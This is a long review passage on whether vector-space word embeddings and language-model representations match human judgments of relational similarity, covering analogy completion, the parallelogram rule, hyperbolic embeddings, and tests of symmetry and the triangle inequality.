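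A tree explains the choice. The number of branches grows exponentially with the distance from the root, but the circumference of a circle in flat space grows only in proportion to its radius, so the outer branches soon run out of room. In hyperbolic space the circumference grows exponentially too. Nickel and Kiela represent this space as the inside of a ball of radius 1, with the distance between points u and v given by

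d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2 |u − v|² / ( (1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²) ) )

Near the edge, the denominator becomes small and distances grow quickly. A gap of 0.1 counts as 0.20 between the centre and a nearby point, but as 1.80 between two points that are both 0.95 from the centre. General nouns can therefore sit near the centre, fairly close to everything, while specific ones spread out near the edge.

The table gives the average position of the correct noun in a list sorted by distance, where 1 is best.

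| Space | 5 dimensions | 200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3,542.3 | 1,157.3 |
| Flat, with one shared offset | 205.9 | 91.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 4.9 | 3.83 |

Using one shared offset helped a great deal, which again suggests that category membership has a real direction. Adding dimensions did little to repair the mismatch, as the average position was 95.3 with 20 dimensions and 91.0 with 200. Hyperbolic space did far better with five dimensions than the shared offset did with 200, even though the offset method could use the order of each pair. Its distance depends on which noun comes first, whereas the hyperbolic distance is the same in both directions.

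All three sets of points came from WordNet's links, not from text. The experiment therefore measures how well each geometry can represent a known hierarchy, whereas word2vec has to infer its hierarchy from neighbouring words. *Poincaré GloVe* (Țifrea, Bécigneul and Ganea, 2018) adapted GloVe to learn points in hyperbolic space from ordinary text. Points in such a space can't simply be subtracted from one another and the result added elsewhere, so the paper instead used parallel transport, which carries a direction along a path while keeping it as constant as the curvature allows. The resulting vectors outperformed strong baselines on word similarity, analogies and the detection of category membership.

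These results make it plausible that flat space is one cause of the poor fit on hierarchies. They don't establish this for human judgments, because detecting that a tulip is a flower is a different task from rating how closely flower:tulip resembles bird:robin.

### What the distance between two words tracks

Whether synonyms can be defined as words whose vectors differ little depends on what closeness between two words measures. Brown and colleagues examined this for the two versions of word2vec, GloVe, and plain tables of PMI values. They trained 96 models on about 1.9 billion words of Wikipedia and film subtitles and kept 84 that worked. They then correlated the cosine between the words in each pair with 19 sets of human ratings, each about a particular relation.

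Word-vector similarity matched human ratings best for nouns, with correlations approaching 0.75 for one set of pairs and about 0.5 for a stricter set, in which raters had to separate similar things from merely associated ones. Correlations for adjectives were almost as high as for the stricter noun set, but for most models those for verbs were half as high or less. This was partly because verbs like *make* and *get* mean little in many phrases. Leaving out pairs with such verbs raised one good model's correlation from 0.30 to 0.39 on one set of verbs and from 0.35 to 0.37 on the other.

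The synonyms in the SemEval norms include nouns, verbs and adjectives, such as car:auto, buy:purchase and rapid:quick. If closeness tracks similarity much better for nouns than for verbs, the lengths of difference vectors aren't comparable between the two, which may be another reason why using length did not fix the poor fit for SIMILAR.

Closeness also tracked several other relations. Words for an action and a typical participant, such as *arrest* and *criminal*, were about as close in GloVe as people's ratings predicted, and so were words for events and the people involved in them. Similarity of colour correlated weakly with closeness, even though pairs like *puck* and *spider* have little else in common. A short difference vector can therefore indicate almost any strong connection between two words.

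The models fitted the ratings for events and things poorly. Raters gave *birthday* and *food* a high score because a birthday party nearly always has food, but the models gave the pair a low score. Most food has nothing to do with birthdays, and the cosine between two words is the same in either direction, so it can't reflect a connection that is strong only one way. *Cemetery* and *gravestone* avoid this problem because each strongly suggests the other. Part of the poor fit arose because most ratings for events and things were near the top of the scale, which left little variation for any model to predict.

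The kind of model also affected which words were close. Skip-gram did best on the similarity ratings, and GloVe took the top ten places on the ratings of other connections. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to GloVe adding each word's context vector to its word vector. Word vectors alone are close when two words can replace each other in a sentence, as *cat* and *rat* can. Adding the context vectors also brings together words that occur side by side, like *cat* and *meow*.

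People seem to use both kinds of closeness. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used 2,539 word triplets. For each triplet, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. For *cat*, most people chose *meow* over *rat*. Linhardt and colleagues then made the same comparisons using the cosines between words' internal vectors in 32 language models of up to nine billion parameters. In every model that had not been further trained to follow instructions, *rat* had a larger cosine with *cat* than *meow* did.

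People also paired *dryer* with *lint* and *surfboard* with *pier*, while the models paired them with *dishwasher* and *toothbrush*. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge by association where models more often judge by kind. They warn against strong conclusions because they show only a few examples, which they chose because people largely agreed with each other and the models consistently disagreed with them.

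Overall, the models matched people well. The average person agreed with the majority choice 82% of the time, and most models did so 77% to 82% of the time at their best layer, the stage of processing whose vectors agreed best with people. The models' figures are slightly inflated because the best layer was chosen after seeing the results. The margin between the two cosines correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how divided people were, so even these vectors captured people's choices better than the strength of those choices.

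The triplets concern single words rather than relations, and the vectors come from language models rather than word2vec or GloVe. The triplets are still relevant to synonyms because the question did not specify what kind of closeness counted, and people's answers suggest that they used different kinds for different words.

### Poor vectors or different strategies

The uneven fit could come from the word vectors or, as Peterson and colleagues suggest, from people comparing different relations in different ways.

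Better vectors would probably help with category membership. Vylomova and colleagues got purer clusters from vectors trained on billions of words than from smaller ones trained on Wikipedia, and the hyperbolic results show that the shape of the space matters. Vectors that separated the senses of a word should also help. But better vectors can't make cosine similarity work for synonyms, because swapping the words reverses the difference vector in every space where subtraction defines the relation. SIMILAR therefore needs a different measure, and so does general contrast. Even if the vectors made all opposites differ in one common direction, word order would still affect the result.

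Evidence that people switch strategies is weaker. The triplets hint that people change their criterion from one word to another, but the examples are few and selected. Brown and colleagues point out that people can follow instructions about what to compare. Someone asked how similar a puck and a spider are would answer very differently if asked about their colour, but a cosine can't be adjusted in this way. They say this often makes it hard to tell whether a model's vectors are at fault or the model just can't focus on the right part of them. People's ability to follow such instructions shows that they are flexible, but not that they use a different strategy for each relation.

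People might also use a single strategy for every relation type, without subtraction. For example, they might identify the relation in each pair, then judge how alike the two relations are. They would identify the relation in both car:auto and buy:purchase as "means the same", and in both old:young and happy:sad as "is the opposite of". Difference vectors would then match the ratings only where the relation happened to coincide with a direction in the space, as it does for farmer:tractor. A mixture of strategies would also produce an uneven fit, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the ratings by relation type.

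Peterson and colleagues lean towards using several geometric rules, perhaps direction for some relations and length for others, with people or models learning which rule suits which relation. The existing ratings would allow a first test, using the absolute cosine for opposites and a comparison of lengths for synonyms. A good fit would mean that the vectors already contained the relational information. The test would be too easy, though, if researchers chose the rule for each type after looking at its ratings. A proper model would have to choose the rule from the two word pairs alone, so it would first have to recognise that *car* and *auto* are synonyms, and this recognition is most of what the difference vector was supposed to provide.

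## Analogies completed by people and by language models

When people supply the last word of an analogy, they often choose one close in meaning to the third word. Peterson and colleagues found that this closeness, which ignores the first two words, predicted people's answers slightly better than the parallelogram rule did. Six years later Liu, Marjieh and colleagues replied, in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, that the rule might still describe what makes an analogy good. They argued that people often produce weak analogies but can recognise better ones.

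### What people answered

Peterson and colleagues had people complete 858 analogies from three sources, with no list of answers to choose from.

Eighty questions came from a 2010 study by Adam Green and colleagues. They form 40 pairs. Both questions in a pair start with the same two words, but one ends with words from the same subject and the other with words from a different subject. For example, answer:riddle::solution:? (*problem*) is paired with answer:riddle::key:? (*lock*). Another 178 came from a 2013 study by Kmiecik and Morrison and cover five relations, such as animal:zoo (kept in) and candle:wax (made of). From the 2013 study, Peterson and colleagues used only questions that at least 90% of its participants had accepted as true analogies.

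The other 600 questions came from the SemEval relation norms. Peterson and colleagues took two subtypes from each of the ten relation types. Within each subtype, they combined each of the three model examples with each of the ten pairs that people had scored as most typical, then removed the last word to make questions such as lateness:hurry::tiredness:?.

| Source of the questions | Questions | People | Average share giving the most common answer | Range across questions |
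|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and co-workers | 80 | 61 | 55% | 13% to 97% |
| Kmiecik and Morrison | 178 | 117 | 53% | 13% to 100% |
| SemEval norms | 600 | 308 | 47% | 6% to 100% |

About 30 people answered each question, and on average about half gave the most common answer. Much of this disagreement is between reasonable answers. For wrench:toolbox::goldfish:?, *bowl*, *tank* and *aquarium* all name places where people keep a goldfish. A test that accepted one answer per question would mark about half of the responses wrong, even if it always accepted the most common one.

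Before testing any rule, Peterson and colleagues discarded answers that only one person had given to a question. This is standard practice and removes many careless answers, but it probably also removes a few good but unusual ones.

### Three ways to rank the vocabulary

Peterson and colleagues compared the parallelogram rule, C:D similarity, and Sadler and Shoben's nearest-neighbour rule. They used the same word2vec and GloVe vectors as in their rating experiment. The nearest-neighbour rule scores words by their similarity to C if A is closer to B than to C, and by their similarity to B otherwise.

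In the analogy answer:riddle::solution:?, the parallelogram rule favours words that differ from *solution* in the same way that *riddle* differs from *answer*. C:D similarity favours words close to *solution*, perhaps *solve* or *resolution*. If *answer* is closer to *solution* than to *riddle*, the nearest-neighbour rule favours words close to *riddle*, such as *puzzle*.

The nearest-neighbour rule is a rough version of the parallelogram. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so D must be close to C if A is close to B, and close to B if A is close to C. The rule uses this closeness but ignores direction. It gives the same ranking as C:D similarity whenever A is closer to B than to C, which is probably usual when the two halves of an analogy concern different subjects.

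For each question, Peterson and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary by each rule's scores and noted where people's answers fell. They expressed each position as a percentage of the vocabulary because the two vocabularies differ in size. In the GloVe vocabulary of 2,196,015 entries, the top 0.1% is about the first 2,200 words.

### How well the rules predicted people's answers

All the rules did far better than chance. Peterson and colleagues write that word2vec captured around 50% of people's answers "with its first response" and that GloVe captured around 80%. These figures almost certainly count all answers in the top 0.1% of the list, not only those in first place. When Liu and colleagues analysed the same answers with GloVe, the parallelogram rule ranked 78% of them in the top 0.1% but only 4.8% first.

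The top 0.1% is easier to reach than it sounds, because its 2,200 places have room for most words related to goldfish. But first place is very hard to reach, because Peterson and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary, including plurals, capitalised forms, misspellings and, apparently, the words of the question. Linzen showed that the word closest to B − A + C is usually C itself.

Peterson and colleagues compared the rules directly on the human answers that the parallelogram rule and C:D similarity ranked differently. C:D similarity ranked 53.9% of these answers higher with word2vec and 56.8% with GloVe. If the rules were equally good, each would rank about 50% higher. Both results were statistically significant (p < .001), but the test assumed that the answers were independent. The 30 or so answers to each question share the same A, B and C, so an offset that makes the parallelogram rule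 rank one answer poorly may well do the same to others.

The parallelogram rule did slightly, but not significantly, better on the most common answer to each question. The nearest-neighbour rule seemed no better than the parallelogram rule with word2vec and fell between the other two rules with GloVe.

Unlike C:D similarity, the parallelogram rule also rewards closeness to B and penalises closeness to A. These two extra terms can help, but they can also make the rule do worse than C:D similarity. For answer:riddle::solution:?, *problem* gains from being close to *riddle* but may lose more from being close to *answer*. For relations without a constant offset, such as synonymy, the extra terms are mostly noise, and they also favour neighbours of B that are unrelated to C.

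Peterson and colleagues averaged these results over all the questions, so the averages don't show whether the parallelogram rule did best on relations like farmer:tractor, where difference vectors match people's ratings well. C:D similarity probably scores best on opposites. *White* is one of the words closest to *black*, so it will rank high for happy:sad::black:? even though C:D similarity uses no information about opposition.

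### Why people's answers lie close to C

Peterson and colleagues suggest that people who feel rushed or confused may rely on word similarity because it is easier to process than a relation. Their participants may well have felt rushed, since the first two groups were paid a dollar to answer 45 questions in about ten minutes, or around 13 seconds per question.

Word associations can influence how children complete analogies. *Context, cortex, and associations* describes a test in which the choices for pig:boar::dog:? include *wolf*, the correct answer, and *cat*, which is more strongly associated with *dog*. In experiments by Sternberg and Nigro, the speed and errors of 9- and 12-year-olds depended on how strongly the possible answers were associated with the third word. *Priming analogical reasoning with false memories* reports a similar bias in adults' mistakes. When adults got analogies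 built around words with two meanings wrong, they tended to choose the word most strongly associated with the third word.

But C:D similarity could also predict the answers of people who did use the relation, because good answers are usually related to C. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often C alone is enough to find the correct answer. The study used Dutch analogies from an online learning game for children, each with five possible answers, all associated with C. Adults who saw only C and the choices picked the correct answer 57% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Eight language models scored between 28% and 62%.

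When a person answers *problem* after *solution*, we can't tell from the answer whether the person thought about riddles. Johnson and colleagues also removed the questions that each model had solved from C alone. On the rest, the three best models still chose correctly 73% to 80% of the time when they saw the whole analogy, which association with C can't explain.

The 53.9% and 56.8% figures are ambiguous in the same way. They show that closeness to C predicts well what people write, but they are weak evidence that people ignored the relation.

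### Answers from language models

Liu and colleagues wanted answers from a source that does not face the same limits of time and memory as people, so they gave 846 of the 858 questions to six language models. Two were from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini and o4-mini), and four had publicly available weights. Each model answered every question 40 times, ten times in each of four wordings.

The models' 203,040 answers contained 5,943 distinct completions, and the 26,265 human answers contained 9,136. People gave about one and a half times as many distinct completions in about an eighth as many answers.

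To measure quality, Liu and colleagues recruited 390 adults in the United States, all native English speakers, and later excluded the 13% who failed too many attention checks. The raters judged 4,048 analogies based on the SemEval questions, some completed by people and some by models. Eight to ten people rated how similar the relation between C and D was to the relation between A and B in each analogy, using the same seven-point scale and example pairs as in the earlier rating experiment. Like Peterson and colleagues, Liu and colleagues left out answers that only one participant or model had given.

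For each question, they averaged the ratings of a group's answers, counting each answer as often as the group had given it. The table shows how far each model's average was above or below people's. The last column compares only the most common answers from each model and from people.

| Model | All answers | Most common answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +0.18 | no significant difference |
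| o4-mini | +0.17 | no significant difference |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.15 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.13 | no significant difference |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.006 (not significant) | −0.10 |

Even the largest advantage is less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and it disappears for the most common answers. People's most common answers made up 64% of all their answers, and the models' made up 85%. (The 64% is higher than the averages in Peterson and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because Liu and colleagues had already dropped the answers that only one person gave.)

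This difference in concentration could produce the whole gap. Suppose the most common answer to a question is rated 6 and every other answer is rated 5, whether a person or a model gives it. People would average 0.64 × 6 + 0.36 × 5 = 5.64, and a model would average 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 5 = 5.85. The model would be ahead by 0.21 even if people also gave every one of its answers.

The models' answers may be more concentrated than people's partly because of the study's design. The human answers came from 30 people, who differ in vocabulary and in how they interpret a question, while 40 answers from one model are more like one person answering 40 times. Liu and colleagues also note as a limitation that their settings for the open models excluded some of the least likely words, but they point out that the comparison of the most common answers is not sensitive to this.

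Liu and colleagues had ratings for 1,869 answers that only models had given, and 217 of them were rated higher than the best human answer to the same question. For enigma:puzzlement::explosion:?, *shock* received 6.38, and the best human answer, *chaos*, received 5.62. With so few raters per analogy, some of these differences must be due to chance.

The gap also varied by relation. People and models mostly agreed on opposites, such as happy:sad::black:white, and raters scored their answers nearly equally. On Object:State (beggar:poverty), the answers differed a lot and the models had one of their largest advantages. For novice:inexperience::child:?, the models often answered *immaturity*, which raters scored 0.35 points higher than people's most common answer, *youth*.

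On Representation (portrait:person), people's and models' answers differed almost as much, but neither group had a significant advantage. For diary:person::biography:?, people tended to answer *author* and models tended to answer *subject*. A diary is both by and about a person, so both answers are reasonable.

### What predicted the higher ratings

Liu and colleagues then tried to explain the models' advantage. For every completed analogy, they computed four quantities:

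- parallelogram alignment, the cosine between B − A and D − C in GloVe
- C:D similarity
- the score from the nearest-neighbour rule
- the logarithm of how common the answer is in English

For each question, they subtracted people's average on each quantity from the model's average. They then used these differences to predict the difference in ratings. Because C:D similarity and the nearest-neighbour score were strongly correlated (0.66), they put the two measures in separate regressions.

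Parallelogram alignment was a positive predictor in both, with standardised coefficients of 0.21 and 0.23. When a model's lead in alignment was one standard deviation larger, its lead in ratings tended to be about a fifth of a standard deviation larger. The nearest-neighbour score had a coefficient near zero (−0.01). C:D similarity had a small negative coefficient (−0.10), so the models' advantage tended to be slightly smaller where their answers were closer to C than people's were.

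A word can be a likely answer because it is close to C and still be a mediocre one, as *youth* and *immaturity* suggest. *Youth* comes to mind easily after *child* and probably lies close to it. But the relation in novice:inexperience is between a person and the absence of something that the person has not yet developed, and *immaturity* fits it better.

Word frequency mattered about as much as alignment, with a coefficient of −0.19. Models had a larger advantage when their answers were rarer than people's. This fits the idea that people write down familiar words but can appreciate less familiar ones, although raters may simply be impressed by unusual words. The effect of alignment remained after Liu and colleagues accounted for frequency.

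Both effects also remained when the analysis included only the most common answers, where the models no longer had an overall advantage. For these answers, the coefficient for alignment was between 0.19 and 0.23. This is stronger evidence for the parallelogram rule than the models' overall advantage is, because differences in how concentrated the answers were can't explain it.

Alignment is the same as the cosine measure of relational similarity, and how well that measure fit Chen and colleagues' ratings varied widely between relation types. A coefficient of about 0.2 over 20 subtypes could therefore be an average of good fits on some subtypes and no fit on others.

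### The models' internal vectors

The models may give better answers because their own representations of words form better parallelograms. Liu and colleagues tested this on the four open models. A language model represents each word it processes as a vector, which it updates at every layer. They extracted these vectors at every fourth layer, once with each word alone and once with the word inside the complete analogy, and recomputed the alignment.

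Alignment in GloVe, a much older and simpler set of vectors than those inside the models that had produced the answers, predicted people's ratings with a coefficient of 0.19. With the models' vectors for single words, the coefficient was 0.09 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.03 and 0.04 for the other three. The models' vectors for words inside the analogy predicted the ratings even less well.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can produce analogies that form parallelograms in GloVe without using a parallelogram itself. This seems right, though the coefficients combine many layers, and a single layer might do better. A model may also represent relations outside its word vectors, for example in the function vectors that researchers have extracted from attention activity.

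The finding also helps interpret the human results, because if language models can give answers that fit the rule without following it, people can too.

### Average rank and the worst misses

C:D similarity also beat the parallelogram rule in Liu and colleagues' analysis when judged by the average position of the answers. With GloVe, the parallelogram rule placed human answers 27,264 positions lower on average than C:D similarity did, and the models' answers 13,355 positions lower.

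Averages like these depend heavily on a few very bad predictions. Suppose one rule puts 99 answers at position 10 and one answer at position 100,000. Its average position is about 1,010. Another rule puts the same 99 answers at position 100 and the last one at 20,000, for an average of 299. The second rule's average is more than three times better, although the rule does worse on 99 of the 100 answers.

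Liu and colleagues found that 1% of the answers accounted for half of the parallelogram rule's average rank for people, and for 80% of it for the models. They point out that it makes little practical difference whether a rule ranks an answer 5,000th or 50,000th, since it has missed the answer either way. But the second miss counts ten times as much in the average. People also gave more odd answers than the models did, which would explain why the gap was about twice as large for people.

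The parallelogram rule is likely to have the worst misses because it subtracts A. An unusual answer that is close to A or far from B can rank very low. Under C:D similarity, an answer with some connection to C still ranks moderately well, whatever A and B are.

Liu and colleagues found that, near the top of the list, the parallelogram rule was better than C:D similarity at retrieving the answers that people and models gave. By the top 0.1%, however, C:D similarity had retrieved 84% of the human answers, compared with 78% for the parallelogram rule.

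The misses also can't explain the result of Peterson and colleagues' direct comparison. They counted how often each rule ranked an answer higher, so a miss by 90,000 places counted the same as a miss by one. With GloVe, C:D similarity still ranked the answer higher 56.8% of the time. The parallelogram rule is probably better at picking the most likely answers and C:D similarity better at covering the rest, with neither far ahead.

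### Training GloVe to form parallelograms

Liu and colleagues tested whether a space with better parallelograms would match people better. They trained an adapter, a function that modifies existing vectors, to bring B − A + C closer to D, then repeated the tests with the modified vectors.

| Measure | Original GloVe | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers that the parallelogram rule ranked first | 4.8% | 9.8% |
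| Correlation of ratings with the cosine between B − A + C and D | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of ratings with the cosine between B − A and D − C | 0.19 | 0.22 |

After training, the share of human answers ranked first doubled, but nine out of ten still ranked lower. Training mainly moved likely answers towards the top and had much less effect on the order of unlikely words, so C:D similarity still gave human answers a better average rank.

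The cosine between B − A + C and D also increases with word similarity, which may explain part of the larger gain in correlation. The correlation rose by only 0.03 with the cosine between the two difference vectors. Liu and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the training, which rewarded accurate offsets rather than parallel directions.

They regard the training result as their strongest evidence that people's ratings follow the geometry of relations and not some peculiarity of GloVe. The result does make a peculiarity of GloVe less likely, since changing the space towards parallelograms improved the match with people. But the training needed the fourth word of each analogy as a target, so the new space had been trained on examples of relations. Its better fit shows that such examples can improve a vector space, and gives little reason to think that vectors learned from ordinary text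 contain the same information.

### Producing analogies and judging them

Older research supports the idea that what brings an analogy to mind differs from what people use to judge it. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* found that the kind of similarity that reminds people of an earlier case differs from the kind that helps them map one case onto another and draw inferences from it. If the same is true of four-word analogies, closeness to C could determine which words people think of, and the relation could determine which of those words they find convincing.

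Judging is also closer to the rule's original purpose. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed it to explain how people choose among answers they can see, whereas Peterson and colleagues' participants had to search their own memories. A rule that predicts choices well could easily fail to predict what people think of in 13 seconds.

However, Liu and colleagues did not test whether the same person produces weak analogies and recognises good ones, because a new group of raters judged answers that other people had written years earlier. The evidence that people produce weak analogies is also thin. The most common human answers were as good as the models' or slightly better, and the weak ones came from the remaining 36%.

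Alignment correlates with ratings, but only weakly. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ratings, and the 0.24 after training accounts for less than 6%. The task probably explains some of this weakness. Nearly every analogy the raters saw was someone's honest attempt at the relation, so the ratings covered a narrow range, and each analogy had few raters. Both may have lowered the correlations, as in the earlier rating experiment. Even so, alignment leaves most of people's preferences among answers unexplained.

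Liu and colleagues suggest that the ratings are part of the problem, because raters also favour what comes to mind first. Raters preferred *author* to *subject* for diary:person::biography:? and *country* to *republic* for elizabeth:queen::ireland:?. They also preferred *meal* to *feast* for sing:dirge::cook:?, although a feast is a kind of meal much as a dirge is a kind of song.

Each example is persuasive, but the argument is risky for a theory of human judgment. If ratings that agree with the parallelogram rule count as evidence for it, and ratings that disagree count as bias, no ratings could count against it. A cleaner test would ask people to complete an analogy, then to choose the better of their own answer and the rule's top-ranked one. Running this test separately for each relation type would also show whether people prefer the rule's answers for farmer:tractor and their own for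 car:auto, as the earlier ratings suggest.

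## Comparisons reversed and chained: symmetry and the triangle inequality

Difference vectors fit people's ratings for some relation types and not others, but that alone doesn't count against vector models in general, because better word vectors or a different distance measure for each relation might close the gap. Peterson and colleagues therefore turned to two rules that distances obey in every space: the distance between two points is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. If a rating depends only on the distance between two relations, people's ratings should follow these rules too, whatever the vectors are.

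### Two rules for distances

Symmetry requires that

d(x, y) = d(y, x)

and the triangle inequality requires that

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

Here x, y and z are the difference vectors of three word pairs. Symmetry in this sense concerns the order of two whole pairs, such as whether car:engine comes before or after face:nose. It differs from the symmetry of relations such as synonymy, where swapping the words within a pair leaves the relation unchanged.

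Cosine similarity and the Euclidean measure are both symmetric, because the dot product of r1 and r2 is the same in either order. Euclidean distance satisfies the triangle inequality, and so does the angle between two vectors, which the cosine determines.

The first evidence against these rules came from comparisons of single items. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, used 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of all 21 pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between groups. On average, students gave higher ratings when asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

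Tversky explained this by treating things as sets of features instead of points. The similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A only) − β f(B only)

where f measures how much weight a set of features carries, and θ, α and β are constants. He assumed that people concentrate on the subject of the comparison, a, so its own features count for more (α > β). Suppose the features that North Korea and China share have a weight of 3, those of North Korea alone a weight of 1, and those of China alone a weight of 5. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.2, and that of China to North Korea is 3 − 4 − 0.2 = −1.2.

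Tversky offered only an example against the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky himself pointed out that ratings can't easily refute the inequality. Dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 violate it, but a rating scale has no fixed point of zero distance, so we can add 3 to each and get 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it.

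Similarity judgments might have followed symmetry and the triangle inequality more closely for relations between words than for countries. Peterson and colleagues note that judgments of relational similarity may depend less on which side is the reference point, so they tested both rules directly.

### Reversing the order

The symmetry experiment used 500 comparisons drawn at random from all the word pairs in the SemEval relation norms. Both pairs came from the same subtype in 220 comparisons, from different subtypes of one type in another 220, and from different types in the other 60. A participant saw one pair and thought about how its words were related. The other pair appeared 600 milliseconds later, and the participant rated the similarity of the two relations from 1 to 7. The 1,003 people who passed the attention checks rated 50 comparisons each, and nobody saw the same comparison in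 both orders. This gave about 50 ratings for each order of each comparison.

The order made a statistically significant difference (p < .05) in 75 of the 500 comparisons. (Chen and colleagues first reported 77.) Chance would produce about 25, so about a third of the 75 may be due to chance. That share is smaller at p < .01, where the published list contains 33 comparisons and chance would produce 5. Only three would remain significant after a correction for running 500 tests.

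| Shown first | Shown second | Rating | Rating in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| angry:smile | exhausted:run | 4.76 | 2.36 |
| hairdresser:comb | pitcher:baseball | 6.10 | 4.84 |
| animal:pig | narrative:epilogue | 3.84 | 2.80 |
| garment:skirt | artwork:sculpture | 6.54 | 6.00 |

Peterson and colleagues explain such cases by noting that a pair can have more than one relation, and the one a person thinks of may depend on which pair comes first. After seeing angry:smile, a person may think that an angry person doesn't want to smile, and then that an exhausted person doesn't want to run. If exhausted:run comes first, the same person may think that running makes people exhausted, which doesn't carry over because smiling doesn't make people angry. Likewise, a hairdresser handles a comb as a pitcher handles a baseball, but someone who sees pitcher:baseball first may think of a player's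 role in a game, which doesn't fit hairdresser:comb.

The explanation is plausible for these pairs, although nobody asked the participants what they were thinking. It works less well for garment:skirt and artwork:sculpture, because a skirt is a kind of garment, a sculpture is a kind of artwork, and it is hard to see what other relation either pair could suggest.

Most of the effects are modest, and only two of the 75 differences are larger than 1.5 points. But with 50 ratings per order, a comparison near the middle of the scale needed a difference of about 0.8 points to reach significance, so many of the remaining 425 comparisons could have smaller order effects that the experiment missed.

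If each word pair has one fixed vector, a symmetric measure compares the vectors, and the rating depends on nothing else, then reversing a comparison should never change its rating, however good the vectors are. Even one real order effect therefore means that at least one of these three assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

However, order effects contribute little to the uneven fit across relation types. The earlier rating experiment showed the two pairs side by side in random left-right order, so its averages mixed both orders. A symmetric measure can predict such an average perfectly. It is wrong only when predicting the ratings for each order separately, and its error is then half the difference between them, usually about half a point.

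### Chaining three pairs

To test the triangle inequality, Peterson and colleagues composed twelve triads of word pairs in which the middle pair shares one relation with the first pair and another with the third. In the triad nurse:patient, mother:baby, frog:tadpole, a nurse looks after a patient as a mother looks after a baby, and a baby grows up to be like its mother as a tadpole grows up to be a frog. Nurse:patient and frog:tadpole share neither relation.

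Sixty people rated how good analogies were, from 1 to 7. Each person saw only one of the three analogies from each triad, so each of these analogies received 20 ratings. Everyone also saw four deliberately bad analogies. The two pairs in each analogy appeared together this time, to encourage people to consider both relations jointly.

Turning these ratings into distances requires an assumption. Peterson and colleagues used a law that Roger Shepard proposed in 1987, according to which similarity falls exponentially with distance:

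s = e^(−d)

Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes

s(x, z) ≥ s(x, y) × s(y, z)

This must hold for every side of the triangle, so the test divides the product of the two larger similarities by the smallest, and a result above 1 is a violation.

The average rating was 5.55 for mother:baby with nurse:patient, 6.35 for mother:baby with frog:tadpole, and 2.45 for nurse:patient with frog:tadpole. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 converts these ratings to similarities of 0.758, 0.892 and 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1. The product of the first two similarities is 0.676, which is 2.80 times the third. Taking negative natural logarithms converts the similarities to distances of 0.28, 0.11 and 1.42, but the triangle inequality allows the third distance to be at most 0.39, the sum of the first two.

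This is the highest result among the twelve triads, based on the published averages. Eleven triads had results above 1. The exception was wedding:bride, aquarium:fish and carton:milk, because people saw little resemblance between a bride at a wedding and a fish in an aquarium. Peterson and colleagues then resampled the original participants 10,000 times, with replacement, to see how much the results varied. The violation of the triangle inequality was reliable in nine of the twelve triads.

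### How firm the violations are

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, had already derived the same product rule for the similarity of single items and examined its assumptions more closely. The rule assumes that similarity falls exponentially with distance, but some researchers use the square of the distance instead, s = e^(−d²). A set of similarities can break the product rule and still satisfy the triangle inequality under the squared version. Applied to Peterson and colleagues' averages, the squared version leaves violations in six of the twelve triads, including the one with the nurse. Yearsley and colleagues prefer the exponential version because the evidence for the squared one comes from people who had practised for a long time on easily confused items.

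Tversky's point about adding a constant also applies here. The nurse triad satisfies the triangle inequality if we add at least 1.03 to every distance given by Shepard's law. That is the distance between a rating of 7 and a rating of about 3.1. Two different word pairs that people call a perfect analogy would then still be far apart, which is possible but hard to justify.

Averaging over people could also create a violation even if every person obeys the rule. Suppose half the raters think of mother:baby only as care and half only as parent and offspring. The first half would rate the two good analogies 1 and 0, the second half would rate them 0 and 1, and everyone would rate the bad analogy 0. Each person's ratings obey the rule, since 1 × 0 is 0, but the averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 break it, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

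The ratings are too high for this explanation. Any two numbers a and b between 0 and 1 satisfy ab ≥ a + b − 1, so if every person obeyed the rule, the average similarity of nurse:patient to frog:tadpole would have to be at least 0.758 + 0.892 − 1 = 0.65. It was 0.242. Ten of the twelve triads fall below the minimum calculated this way, though sampling error could account for a few that miss it by a small margin.

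The larger limitation is that Peterson and colleagues composed the triads to produce violations of the triangle inequality, so the results show that violations exist but not how common they are. The order experiment gives some idea of how common order effects are, because it used random comparisons.

Results for single triplets suggest that even well-chosen examples often don't violate the triangle inequality. Yearsley and colleagues asked 388 people to rate 40 triplets of countries or things, all picked because a violation seemed likely. Random answers would produce a violation about 25% of the time. The violation rate was significantly higher than that for 14 of the 40 triplets, and it exceeded half the participants for only two. The rate for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia was 41%.

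### How much the rule restricts cosines

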